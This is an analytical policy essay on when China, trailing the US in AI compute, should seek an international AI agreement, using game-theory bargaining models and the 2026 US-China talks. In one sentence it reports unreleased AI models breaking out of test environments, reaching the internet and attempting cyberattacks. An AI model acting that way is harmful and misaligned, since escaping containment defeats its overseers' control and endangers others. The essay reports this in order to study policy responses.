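# When a country behind in computing power should seek an international AI agreement

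## The choice between an early and a late agreement

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment between governments about how their countries will develop, test or use AI systems. The timing of such an agreement matters a lot to a country with less computing power than its rival. Its government can propose limits now, while the rival is ahead and nobody knows how strong either country will become, or it can keep building and negotiate later, once it has shown what it can do. China faces this choice with the United States. It has a small fraction of American computing power, but its AI models are only months behind, and in 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on AI.

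A country with less computing power than its rival takes a risk whether it seeks an agreement early or late. If it signs early, it may lock itself into second place when it has the least bargaining power. If it waits, the terms may improve, but the leading country may also pull so far ahead that it no longer sees any point in a deal. Meanwhile, both countries face whatever dangers unrestricted development brings. Much depends on each country's outside option, meaning what it can expect without an agreement. A government that expects to do well without a deal will hold out for good terms.

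An early agreement comes before the trailing country has built the chips, data centres and models that would determine how capable it can become, so both governments have to guess at its potential when they bargain. A late agreement comes after the trailing country has built them and its rival has seen the results. Building and revealing usually happen together, but not always. A government might finish a large computing cluster in secret, and its rival would go on bargaining as if the cluster did not exist. Or a laboratory might release an impressive model that it trained on imported chips, then find that it cannot buy enough of them for the next one. A treaty signed in 2027 could therefore count as early or late, depending on what Chinese developers had built and revealed by then.

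How long an agreement lasts is a separate question from when it is signed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how an agreement to restrain the most capable models might end. It distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens a limit once the parties have met some test, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. Finke surveyed the Washington Naval Treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris Agreement and several others, and found none that specifies when the whole treaty lapses. They mostly regulate how a single dissatisfied member may leave. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation that the parties founded at the start sets the conditions for safe development. Finke would also let parties withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. If a trailing country signed such an agreement early, terms it accepted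 in ignorance would bind it only until the period ended, so it would risk much less than by signing a permanent agreement at the same time.

### Compute and the capability lag

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Developers need a great deal of it to train a new model, to run the experiments that lead to better training methods, and to serve customers once a model is on sale.

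Building compute is slow and expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, puts the 2026 spending of the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion and estimates that a US data centre takes 24 months on average from project approval to running chips. The quickest projects take much less time. Finke cites one frontier facility that was completed in around four months. The balance of compute between two countries can therefore change noticeably within a year or two, provided both can get chips.

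China's difficulty is with chips, because US export controls keep the best ones out of the country. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could license, and that Chinese firms had ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That supply is still small. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, cites an analysis of company roadmaps that puts the 2026 output of Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, at 4% of Nvidia's in total processing performance.

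Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, published the most recent estimate of national shares of AI compute in late October 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that, by this estimate, the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and its share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 10% measured by performance and about 18% measured by number of chips, so the average AI chip in China delivers a little over half the performance of the world average.

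Epoch worked mainly from customs records, since plants in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. This kind of count is probably least reliable for smuggled chips and for those that Chinese firms make and package at home. Chip ownership is also an imperfect measure of how much computing power Chinese companies use, because they can rent it from data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict that practice on 16 November.

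Other measures give different gaps. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, which is close to Epoch's figure. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026, counting sites still under construction. But those sites account for only about 27% of deployed AI compute, so the comparison leaves out most of either country's compute.

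A Chinese estimate shows a much smaller gap. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference in September 2026 that China has 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46% (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu's measure appears to include general-purpose computing as well as AI chips, which would explain much of the difference. Epoch's figures are the better guide to who can train the strongest models.

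The gap in what the models can do is much smaller. The capability lag is how many months ago the leading side's best models were only as capable as the trailing side's are now. For China, Finke uses Emberson's 2026 estimate of about seven months. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that US systems were at least several months ahead, and called such estimates "necessarily uncertain". They are uncertain partly because outsiders can only compare models they have access to. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026 instead of releasing it generally, and it says Chinese laboratories now also tend to keep their best models proprietary. The lag between the best unreleased models could be longer or shorter than seven months.

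The same lag in months can matter much more when AI progress is fast, because it can represent a larger gap in capability. Using Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A country that gets a similar model six months after its rival is exposed during that time to whatever the rival chooses to do with it.

"Parity", or rough equality, therefore needs a qualifier. China is months away from parity in capability and nowhere near parity in compute.

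As a rough illustration, if the compute behind the best models grew fourfold every year and nothing else affected capability, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute would trail by about 17 months. The estimated lag is less than half that, so something besides total compute must be keeping the lag short.

Part of the explanation is probably that a country's total computing power is a poor guide to how much goes into any single training run. The leading side's companies use much of their hardware to serve customers, while a trailing side can concentrate what it has on a few models. Following also takes fewer resources than leading. Anthropic credits the Chinese laboratories with real talent but puts most weight on loopholes in the export controls and on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Anthropic competes with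 these laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls, so its ranking of the causes deserves some caution. However, executives at leading Chinese laboratories have themselves complained that a shortage of chips holds them back, which supports part of Anthropic's account.

Better algorithms and data also produce more capability from the same compute, though how much more is disputed. Finke expects them to keep raising capability even if training compute is capped. Anthropic points out that laboratories need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and expects AI systems that do research to make algorithmic progress depend even more on compute. If Anthropic is right, a trailing side with a tenth of the world's compute cannot count on staying only seven months behind, which is a reason to seek an agreement sooner.

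### What an agreement could cover

Proposals range from a telephone line to a complete halt. They differ most in what they would ask the trailing side to give up.

| Type of agreement | What the governments undertake | What the trailing side gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident channel | To warn each other of serious AI incidents | Almost nothing, beyond admitting to an incident |
| Rule on military use | To keep humans involved in major military decisions | Some freedom to automate its forces |
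| Shared testing | To exchange methods or results from tests of new models | Information about its models, if it shares results |
| Limit on training | To keep each training run below an agreed amount of compute | Nothing or a great deal, depending on the level |
| Pause | To stop training more capable models | The chance to catch up by building |

Even talking has a small drawback. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A trailing country that wants its rival to remain uncertain about its capabilities will see that as a loss, but one that thinks its rival underestimates it may welcome the chance to correct the impression.

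How much a country gives up by accepting a military rule depends on the rule's wording. According to Anthropic, Chinese military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with American forces and eventually overtake them. A ban on autonomous weapons would interfere with that plan, while a promise that a human will approve the launch of any major operation would barely affect it and would not restrict research at all.

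The compute gap begins to matter when an agreement limits training, and the level of the limit determines which side it constrains. Suppose the leading side's next model would take ten units of compute and the trailing side has only three. A ceiling of five units would constrain only the leading side until the trailing side can use more than five, while a ceiling of two would constrain both immediately. Under either ceiling, the leading side keeps its larger stock of chips and can use them to run more experiments and more copies of its finished models. Such a limit also wouldn't pause AI progress because, as Finke notes, algorithms and data keep improving. Finke imagines the parties raising the ceiling in steps as they become satisfied that doing so is safe.

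A pause is an agreed halt to training more capable models, and its effect on the trailing country depends on where each side must stop. If each country stops at its current level, the lag stays the same during the pause. If both promise only not to go beyond the best model that exists anywhere, the trailing country may keep working until it reaches that level, and only the leading country has to stop at once. The first version is harsher on the trailing country. It might still suit one that expected to fall further behind, but not one that expected to catch up within a year. Unlike a hotline, limits and pauses also require some way of checking compliance.

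### US–China talks, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have so far stayed at the least demanding end of this range. They held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi and President Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, and Chow reports that their governments agreed there to start a new round of talks on AI safety.

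On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the talks left out chip export controls, where a country short of compute would most want concessions. China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

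Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. At its close, the two sides announced a communication channel for incidents and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November. Their accounts match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents alongside the American one, uses "AI" throughout, as does *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua.

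The channel is still little more than an intention. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

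Beijing has publicly welcomed the dialogue, judging by The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Washington has been more guarded. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. Some in the American industry would also prefer to negotiate later, when the US lead is larger. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they go best when the United States has a large advantage, and it wants policies that could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A trailing country that delays an agreement may therefore have a rival that also prefers to delay.

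Bessent set out the American plan for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. The two sides would share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control. The plan contained no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a television interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This is Bessent's summary of a conversation, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. In the same interview, according to AsiaOne, Bessent defended the tighter chip restrictions that the Commerce Department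 had announced that week and said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

None of these steps limits how much compute either country may acquire, how large a model it may train or how capable that model may be. Neither country has to test a model before releasing it or let inspectors see its data centres, and the United States has tightened its chip controls during the talks. China has therefore given up very little under the 2026 agreements, and they have done nothing to restrain the United States. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely and that narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible, and events since then have been consistent with that judgment. The two presidents are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they have tariff cuts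 and a trade truce to settle.

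## How the compute gap shapes the terms each side will accept

A limit on training or a pause would require much more of both governments than the 2026 talks have. Each would sign only if it preferred the terms to having no agreement, and the terms that meet this condition for both sides make up the bargaining range. The compute gap affects where that range lies, and therefore how good a deal the trailing side can realistically hope for.

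### The bargaining range

The standard derivation comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which explains why states fight even though they could avoid the costs of war by settling beforehand. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the two states c_A and c_B. A can expect p − c_A from fighting, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more. B can expect 1 − p − c_B, so it prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than p + c_B. Both therefore prefer settling to fighting whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B.

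Fearon illustrates this with two sides dividing $100. Each has an even chance of winning the whole sum in a war that would cost it $20, so each expects $30 from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each side more than $30.

The same calculation applies to an unrestricted AI race whose costs and dangers again amount to $20 for each side. If the leading side has an 80% chance of winning, it expects $60 from racing. The trailing side expects nothing, because its 20% chance of the prize is worth $20, the same as its costs. The leader will therefore hold out for more than $60, and the trailing side will accept any share. The range is still $40 wide, so a deal is still possible, but the range has moved and no longer includes an equal split. In this simple model, the compute gap determines where the range lies and the cost of racing determines how wide it is.

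Fearon's result depends on some assumptions that may not hold for AI. The two sides must roughly agree on their odds of winning. If each were certain of winning the $100, each would hold out for $80 and no split could satisfy both. Each side must also like half the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. That may be less true when the prize is a technology that some people expect to bring lasting dominance. Finally, the sides must be able to divide what they are bargaining over. Fearon thinks states can nearly always do this in principle, by paying each other or adding other issues to the deal, and governments can set a compute limit at any level.

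A race also differs from a war in that it is already under way, so a government that refuses to bargain gets its outside option without doing anything.

### When a leader will accept equal terms

Even an 80% chance of winning may not be enough reason to refuse an equal agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss agreements that would rely on AI chips with an extra built-in processor, which could prove to outsiders how the owner had used the chip. Their appendix contains a small model of whether governments would keep to such an agreement, and they also apply it to the decision to join.

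An equal agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race without a catastrophe is worth U(W), and losing it is worth 0. A catastrophe, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI systems, is also worth 0 to both. A government that stays out gets U(W) only if it wins and there is no catastrophe, so it should join when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(win) < 1

Here P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(win) is the government's chance of winning if it doesn't.

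Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 as a reasonable value for winning and 10% as a reasonable chance of catastrophe. The 10% figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie chose a higher number because they were considering a world without coordination. With these values, a government should join if its chance of winning is below 74%. They add that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning may find it worthwhile to join, but this is true only if catastrophe is more likely or winning is worth less than in their main example.

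Whether a leader with a given lead signs an agreement can depend on how likely it thinks catastrophe is. Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 1.5 and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.84, less than the agreement, so it signs. If it puts the chance at 10%, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, more than the agreement, so it refuses.

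| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Value of racing to a leader with an 80% chance | Value of racing to the trailing side | Leader signs if its chance of winning is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.14 | 0.29 | 70% |
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | 83% |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.21 | 95% |

The leader's view of the danger can therefore matter more than the gap. If the leader sees a 10% chance of catastrophe, it refuses to sign even if the trailing side cuts the leader's odds of winning from 95% to 80%. If it sees a 30% chance, it signs whether its odds of winning are 60% or 90%. Once the chance of catastrophe passes one-third, it signs however far ahead it is. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), which would be two-thirds, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W).) These results depend on how much winning is worth. If it is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a leader that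 sees a 30% chance of catastrophe signs only if its odds of winning are below 71%, so the gap matters again.

The model treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. This simplification particularly affects the trailing side. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, then at a 30% chance of catastrophe the value of racing rises from 0.84 to 0.88 for the leader and from 0.21 to 0.38 for the trailing side. A country that could live with second place therefore has a much better alternative to an agreement than one that expects defeat to be ruinous.

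The model also holds the danger fixed, but a leader that is far ahead could use some of its lead to be careful. Suppose a leader with a 95% chance of winning believes that going more slowly would cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 15%. Racing is then worth 1.21 to the leader, so it refuses an agreement. A growing gap can therefore hurt the trailing side both by improving the leader's odds of winning and by making the race look safer to the leader. A lead as long as the one Anthropic wants could plausibly have both effects.

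American officials sound confident about their odds in the AI race. In June, Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Bessent calling the United States "an AI superpower" and putting China second. Officials' view of the danger may be changing. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for slower development. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. This concern has not yet produced any limit on AI development, and Washington probably still values racing more than an equal agreement.

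### What the trailing side can offer or threaten

A leader that turns down an equal agreement may still accept one that favours it. Aarne and Petrie point out that the trailing side could offer concessions until joining became worthwhile for the leader. In the 10% case above, the leader needs only 0.08 more. If the trailing side gives up 0.1 and the leader gains the same amount, the leader has 1.1 and signs. The trailing side has 0.9, which is over three times what it could expect from racing. It could give up as much as 0.73 before racing became the better choice.

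The trailing side has leverage to improve its terms if it can make a deal better for the leader or make the absence of a deal worse. On these numbers, it doesn't need much. The practical difficulty is finding a benefit the leader cannot easily get another way, or a harm it cannot easily avoid another way.

**Concessions on other issues.** States have often settled disputes by trading one thing for another. Fearon mentions the American purchases of Louisiana and Alaska, and notes that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. He adds that nationalism has made territory much harder to trade. China might offer to buy large amounts of American goods, accept stricter inspections than the United States does, or give American companies better access to its market. Soon after the first AI safety summit in November 2023, Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for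 Defense of Democracies told Fox News that American companies had an incentive to trade away whatever leverage they held to get that access.

Picarsic thought that no AI deal with China made sense for the United States, and Gordon Chang of the Gatestone Institute argued that a country so far ahead had little to gain from one. Chang also objected that nobody could enforce the deal, a problem that a concession on trade would not solve. In one tabletop exercise, China had nothing to offer.

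**Critical minerals.** China showed in the 2025 rare-earth dispute that it would withhold materials that American industry needs. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* counts this among the reasons China now negotiates more confidently. In the 10% case, the leader would prefer an equal agreement if a cut-off reduced the value of racing by just 8%.

Minerals are probably China's strongest source of leverage at present, but Beijing also needs that leverage to bargain over chips and tariffs, not only limits on AI. Each concession it wins leaves it with less to bargain with. Stan (2026) reports in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that China promised "necessary measures" when Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November 2026, while a deadline for a minerals deal was approaching. The threat evidently did not stop Washington from issuing the rule. Using the leverage also gives American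 buyers a reason to develop other suppliers, so it may be weaker in a few years.

**Open release of models.** Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, the numbers a user needs to run a model independently. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this to Huawei's strategy in telecoms. China gives the weights away, sells the technology around them and benefits from the resulting dependence. If free models reduce what American companies can earn from being ahead, they reduce the value of winning. In the 10% case, the leader changes its mind once winning is worth less than about 1.39 instead of 1.5.

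However, open release is a seriously flawed bargaining tool because a developer cannot take back published weights, so China can trade only its future releases. Those releases compete with American models from months earlier, and Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models private. Washington can also limit the effect of open release at home. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* suggests requiring cloud providers and model-hosting sites to check that foreign open models have passed American safety certification, though this would do little about users in other countries. China may gain more by offering to restrict open release than by threatening to continue it, since a leading country worried about misuse would value a promise not to publish the most dangerous models.

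### Sabotage and racing

The trailing side could also threaten to disrupt the leader's most ambitious projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. They could covertly degrade a training run or physically damage a data centre. Each state expects this response, so none makes the bid.

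A believable threat to sabotage the leader's project gives a country with little compute valuable leverage, because sabotage may take far fewer resources than matching the project. In the 10% case, the country would only have to cut the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 73% to make an equal agreement the better option.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, argues that the threat of sabotage "just isn't credible" because neither country has the means to carry it out short of nuclear weapons. This seems a strong objection to the claim that sabotage could reliably stop a determined leading country, but a weaker one to the claim that it could cause delays and shift the odds by a few percentage points. Retaliation might well hurt China more than the United States, however, because China has so few large AI data centres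 that it could lose much of its capacity at a few sites.

In another RAND paper, sabotage is the expected outcome, not just a threat that keeps the peace. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be better off cooperating, which gives the highest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and the option of striking first, each of which makes the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes existential risks that accumulate over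 time.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also RAND researchers, reach a similar conclusion about danger in a model that leaves out sabotage. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Whoever gets AGI first receives A and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If one country accelerates alone, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost, c, for the extra danger. A country gains from accelerating alone when

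(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone is worth an extra 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate, and each ends up with 6 instead of the 7 it would get at the baseline pace. If the shared cost is 2, neither gains by accelerating alone. Restraint is then stable, but so is racing, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that each side needs some way to verify the other's restraint even when the danger gives both a reason to cooperate.

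Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. According to Abraham and colleagues, whether restraint is rational depends on whether governments think the shared danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

A longer version of their model also covers timing. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Holding back can then make sense even when the shared cost is only 1, provided restraint brings higher ordinary returns than accelerating alone. In the example above, restraint must bring an extra 0.02 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and an extra 0.2 if the chance is 50%. So if governments care more about being first than about the danger, cooperation gets harder as AGI approaches, which favours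 an early agreement. If they care more about the danger, restraint becomes easier to sustain as AGI approaches.

These results are less informative about a large compute gap, because Abraham and colleagues assume two equal countries with the same beliefs. A country with a tenth of the world's compute might gain only a few points of probability by accelerating. If so, it would be less tempted to cheat than an equal rival would be.

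### Throttling the trailing side

The leading side can also try to make the trailing side worse off without a deal. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

On the figures used so far, China expects 0.27 from racing, so it should accept a deal that gives it much less than equality. It might still refuse if it thinks permanent second place is hardly better than losing the race. If it values such a deal at 0.25, it refuses when it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, because racing is then worth 0.27. At 30%, racing is worth only 0.21, so it accepts. Agreement therefore depends on the trailing side's view of the danger as well as the leader's.

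Some evidence suggests that Chinese strategists do see arms control this way. Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* reports that leading military strategists call it a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a meeting in Beijing where its American author mentioned US–Soviet nuclear coordination and was told, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." These sources support Goldstein and Salib's claim about permanent second place, but they don't show that China would refuse to be second for five years under an agreement that then expired.

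The effect of throttling depends on what the United States restricts. Restricting chips and rented computing power changes each side's odds of winning. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the restrictions cut China's chance of winning from 20% to 10%. Racing is then worth 0.14 to China instead of 0.27, so China should accept worse terms. But racing is also worth 1.22 to the United States instead of 1.08, so Washington has even less reason to offer an equal agreement. The bargaining range shifts in the United States' favor without widening. Throttling of this kind would therefore produce a mutual deal only if Washington were willing to accept less than its stronger position could get.

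A restriction on ordinary trade would make holding out more harmful to China without changing the odds very much. It would also hurt the American economy, so the United States would be worse off without a deal too, and the range of terms both sides would accept would widen from both ends. It is doubtful that the restriction would hurt China enough. ChinaFile notes that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and is less vulnerable to tariff threats than before. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that coercive trade tools failed because commercial links between the two countries were already too entrenched.

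Chips give Washington more bargaining power. The Council on Foreign Relations considers export controls the biggest single constraint on China's AI development. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips, combined with limits on distillation, could widen the gap between the two countries' models through 2027. Even so, China has shown that it will accept a shortage of chips for the sake of independence. Beijing effectively banned Nvidia's H20 and then kept out the better H200 after Washington had allowed its export, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice*. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced a move to Huawei's chips. Offering to sell China more second-tier chips is therefore unlikely to win a significant concession. Offering the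 best chips might, but it would also reduce the American lead.

A threat to throttle also has to include a believable promise to stop. If China expects the controls to stay in place whatever it signs, it has no reason to sign. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes the United States as choosing between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of chip and compute controls, and considers a middle path more likely than either. Washington can use its controls as leverage only to the extent that it is willing to lift them in exchange for something. Bessent's defence of the November restrictions suggests that it is mostly unwilling to do so.

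### Sharing knowledge with the trailing side

The leader could instead reward the trailing side for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the reward is knowledge. Two states accumulate AI discoveries through research. At some unknown point, one state reaches "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives that state a lasting advantage. Until then, discoveries bring ordinary benefits, and research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

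Under the bargain, the trailing side stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the trailing side resumes research, both go back to racing permanently. The bargain makes the leader certain to finish first. The trailing side gets a growing stock of technology without having to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is trying new things.

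In Stafford and Trager's model, if ordinary AI advances are not very valuable, the trailing side is most willing to stop when it is far behind, because it then has little reason to continue. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If ordinary advances are more valuable, the trailing side will keep researching however far behind it is, unless the leader offers it a bargain. The leader will do so only if the trailing side is close enough to have a real chance of overtaking it, and the trailing side will accept only if it is not so close that it would rather race. They call this the Goldilocks effect. In one worked case, the bargain holds only when the gap is exactly two discoveries, because the trailing side prefers to race when the gap is one and the leader prefers to race when it is three or more. If ordinary advances are more valuable still, no gap allows a bargain.

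Paying the trailing side in money often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. While the trailing side stays out of the race, the gap grows and the leader has less to fear from it, so at some point the leader would stop paying. The trailing side can foresee this and would return to racing shortly before. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats until no payments are made at all. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the gap constant, so the trailing side can always threaten to start racing again. Money does work for some values in the model, for instance when discoveries are rare and the payments would last a long time.

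The bargain can also hold when monitoring is poor. Stafford and Trager consider a trailing side that can do research in secret, and find that it still prefers not to if transformative AI is a long way off, or if accidents are likely or severe. Secret research becomes more tempting if the two sides believe that the decisive breakthrough is close.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons, and countries without them objected. Several of those countries could have built a bomb within a decade, and the superpowers added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. It is uncertain how much of this is due to the bargain. They cite a historian who denies that the United States meant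 to commit itself to such a trade, and studies finding that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

AI is already so valuable commercially and militarily that China would probably keep developing it however far it was behind the United States. If so, a bargain of this kind is possible only within a limited range of gaps, if at all. It is hard to say whether China is in that range, because the model has only one gap, while China is behind in both capability and compute. Its short capability lag makes it a serious competitor that the United States might want to pay. Its small share of compute makes it less likely to win and gives American officials a reason to wait for the threat to fade.

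Both governments would find the terms difficult to accept. China would have to let the United States reach transformative AI first, which is close to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to reject. The United States would have to hand over technology, while its current policy is to restrict chips and discourage distillation. Chang warned in 2023 that even a much looser agreement would let technology flow to China. Stafford and Trager mention a milder alternative, in which the leader lets the trailing side use a technology without explaining how it works. The United States could give China access to its finished models this way, but it could also cut off that access, and China would have learned little to help it resume the race.

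## How a changing balance of power affects the best date

Each side's odds of winning the race will change while the governments talk. A country that expects better odds in a few years has a reason to put off an agreement until then, and its rival has the same reason to want one now. The rival also has to consider whether a deal signed today would survive the shift in odds.

### The commitment problem

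Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that both sides want today fails because one of them will later be able and willing to break it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how this can lead to war even when both states fully know each other's strength. In the model, two states divide a new benefit each year. They can split this year's benefit, but nobody can enforce a promise about next year's. Either state can go to war to settle the division for good, but war destroys part of the benefit.

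Suppose each year's benefit is worth 1 and both states value next year's at 90% of this year's. All the benefits, present and future, are worth 10 today. War would destroy a fifth of that. The stronger state has an 80% chance of winning now, so war is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 to it. Next year its chance will fall to 40% because the other state is growing stronger.

The rising state wants to avoid a war this year, while it is weak, so it offers its stronger rival benefits in return for peace. It can hand over all of this year's benefit, worth 1, and promise a share of later years. But by next year it could get 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 by fighting, and nobody will believe a promise to settle for less. That leaves at most 5.2 for the rival, which is worth 4.68 today, so the best believable offer is 5.68. The rival goes to war because it can get 6.4 that way, even though some split of the full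 10 would have been better for both states.

If the rising state's chance of winning grew from 20% to only 40%, the best believable offer would be 7.12 and there would be no war. Powell's general result is that bargaining fails when the shift in what the rising side can secure by force is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of the benefit, the rising state's chance of winning jumps by Δ, and both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

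Δ × (1 − d) > d

The jump has to exceed 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the benefit, but just over 5 points is enough if war would destroy a twentieth. This is worrying for AI because the leading side has less destructive ways than war to protect its position, such as tighter chip controls or covert sabotage. But those measures settle much less than a war would, so the formula probably overstates how readily a government would use them.

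Which government has more reason to settle early depends on how the balance is shifting. If China is catching up, Beijing wants to postpone permanent terms and Washington should want to settle while it is ahead, though Washington cannot be sure that a stronger China would still honour the settlement. If the gap is widening, China has the stronger reason to settle now, but it has to consider whether an American government with a two-year lead would keep to terms it had accepted with a seven-month lead.

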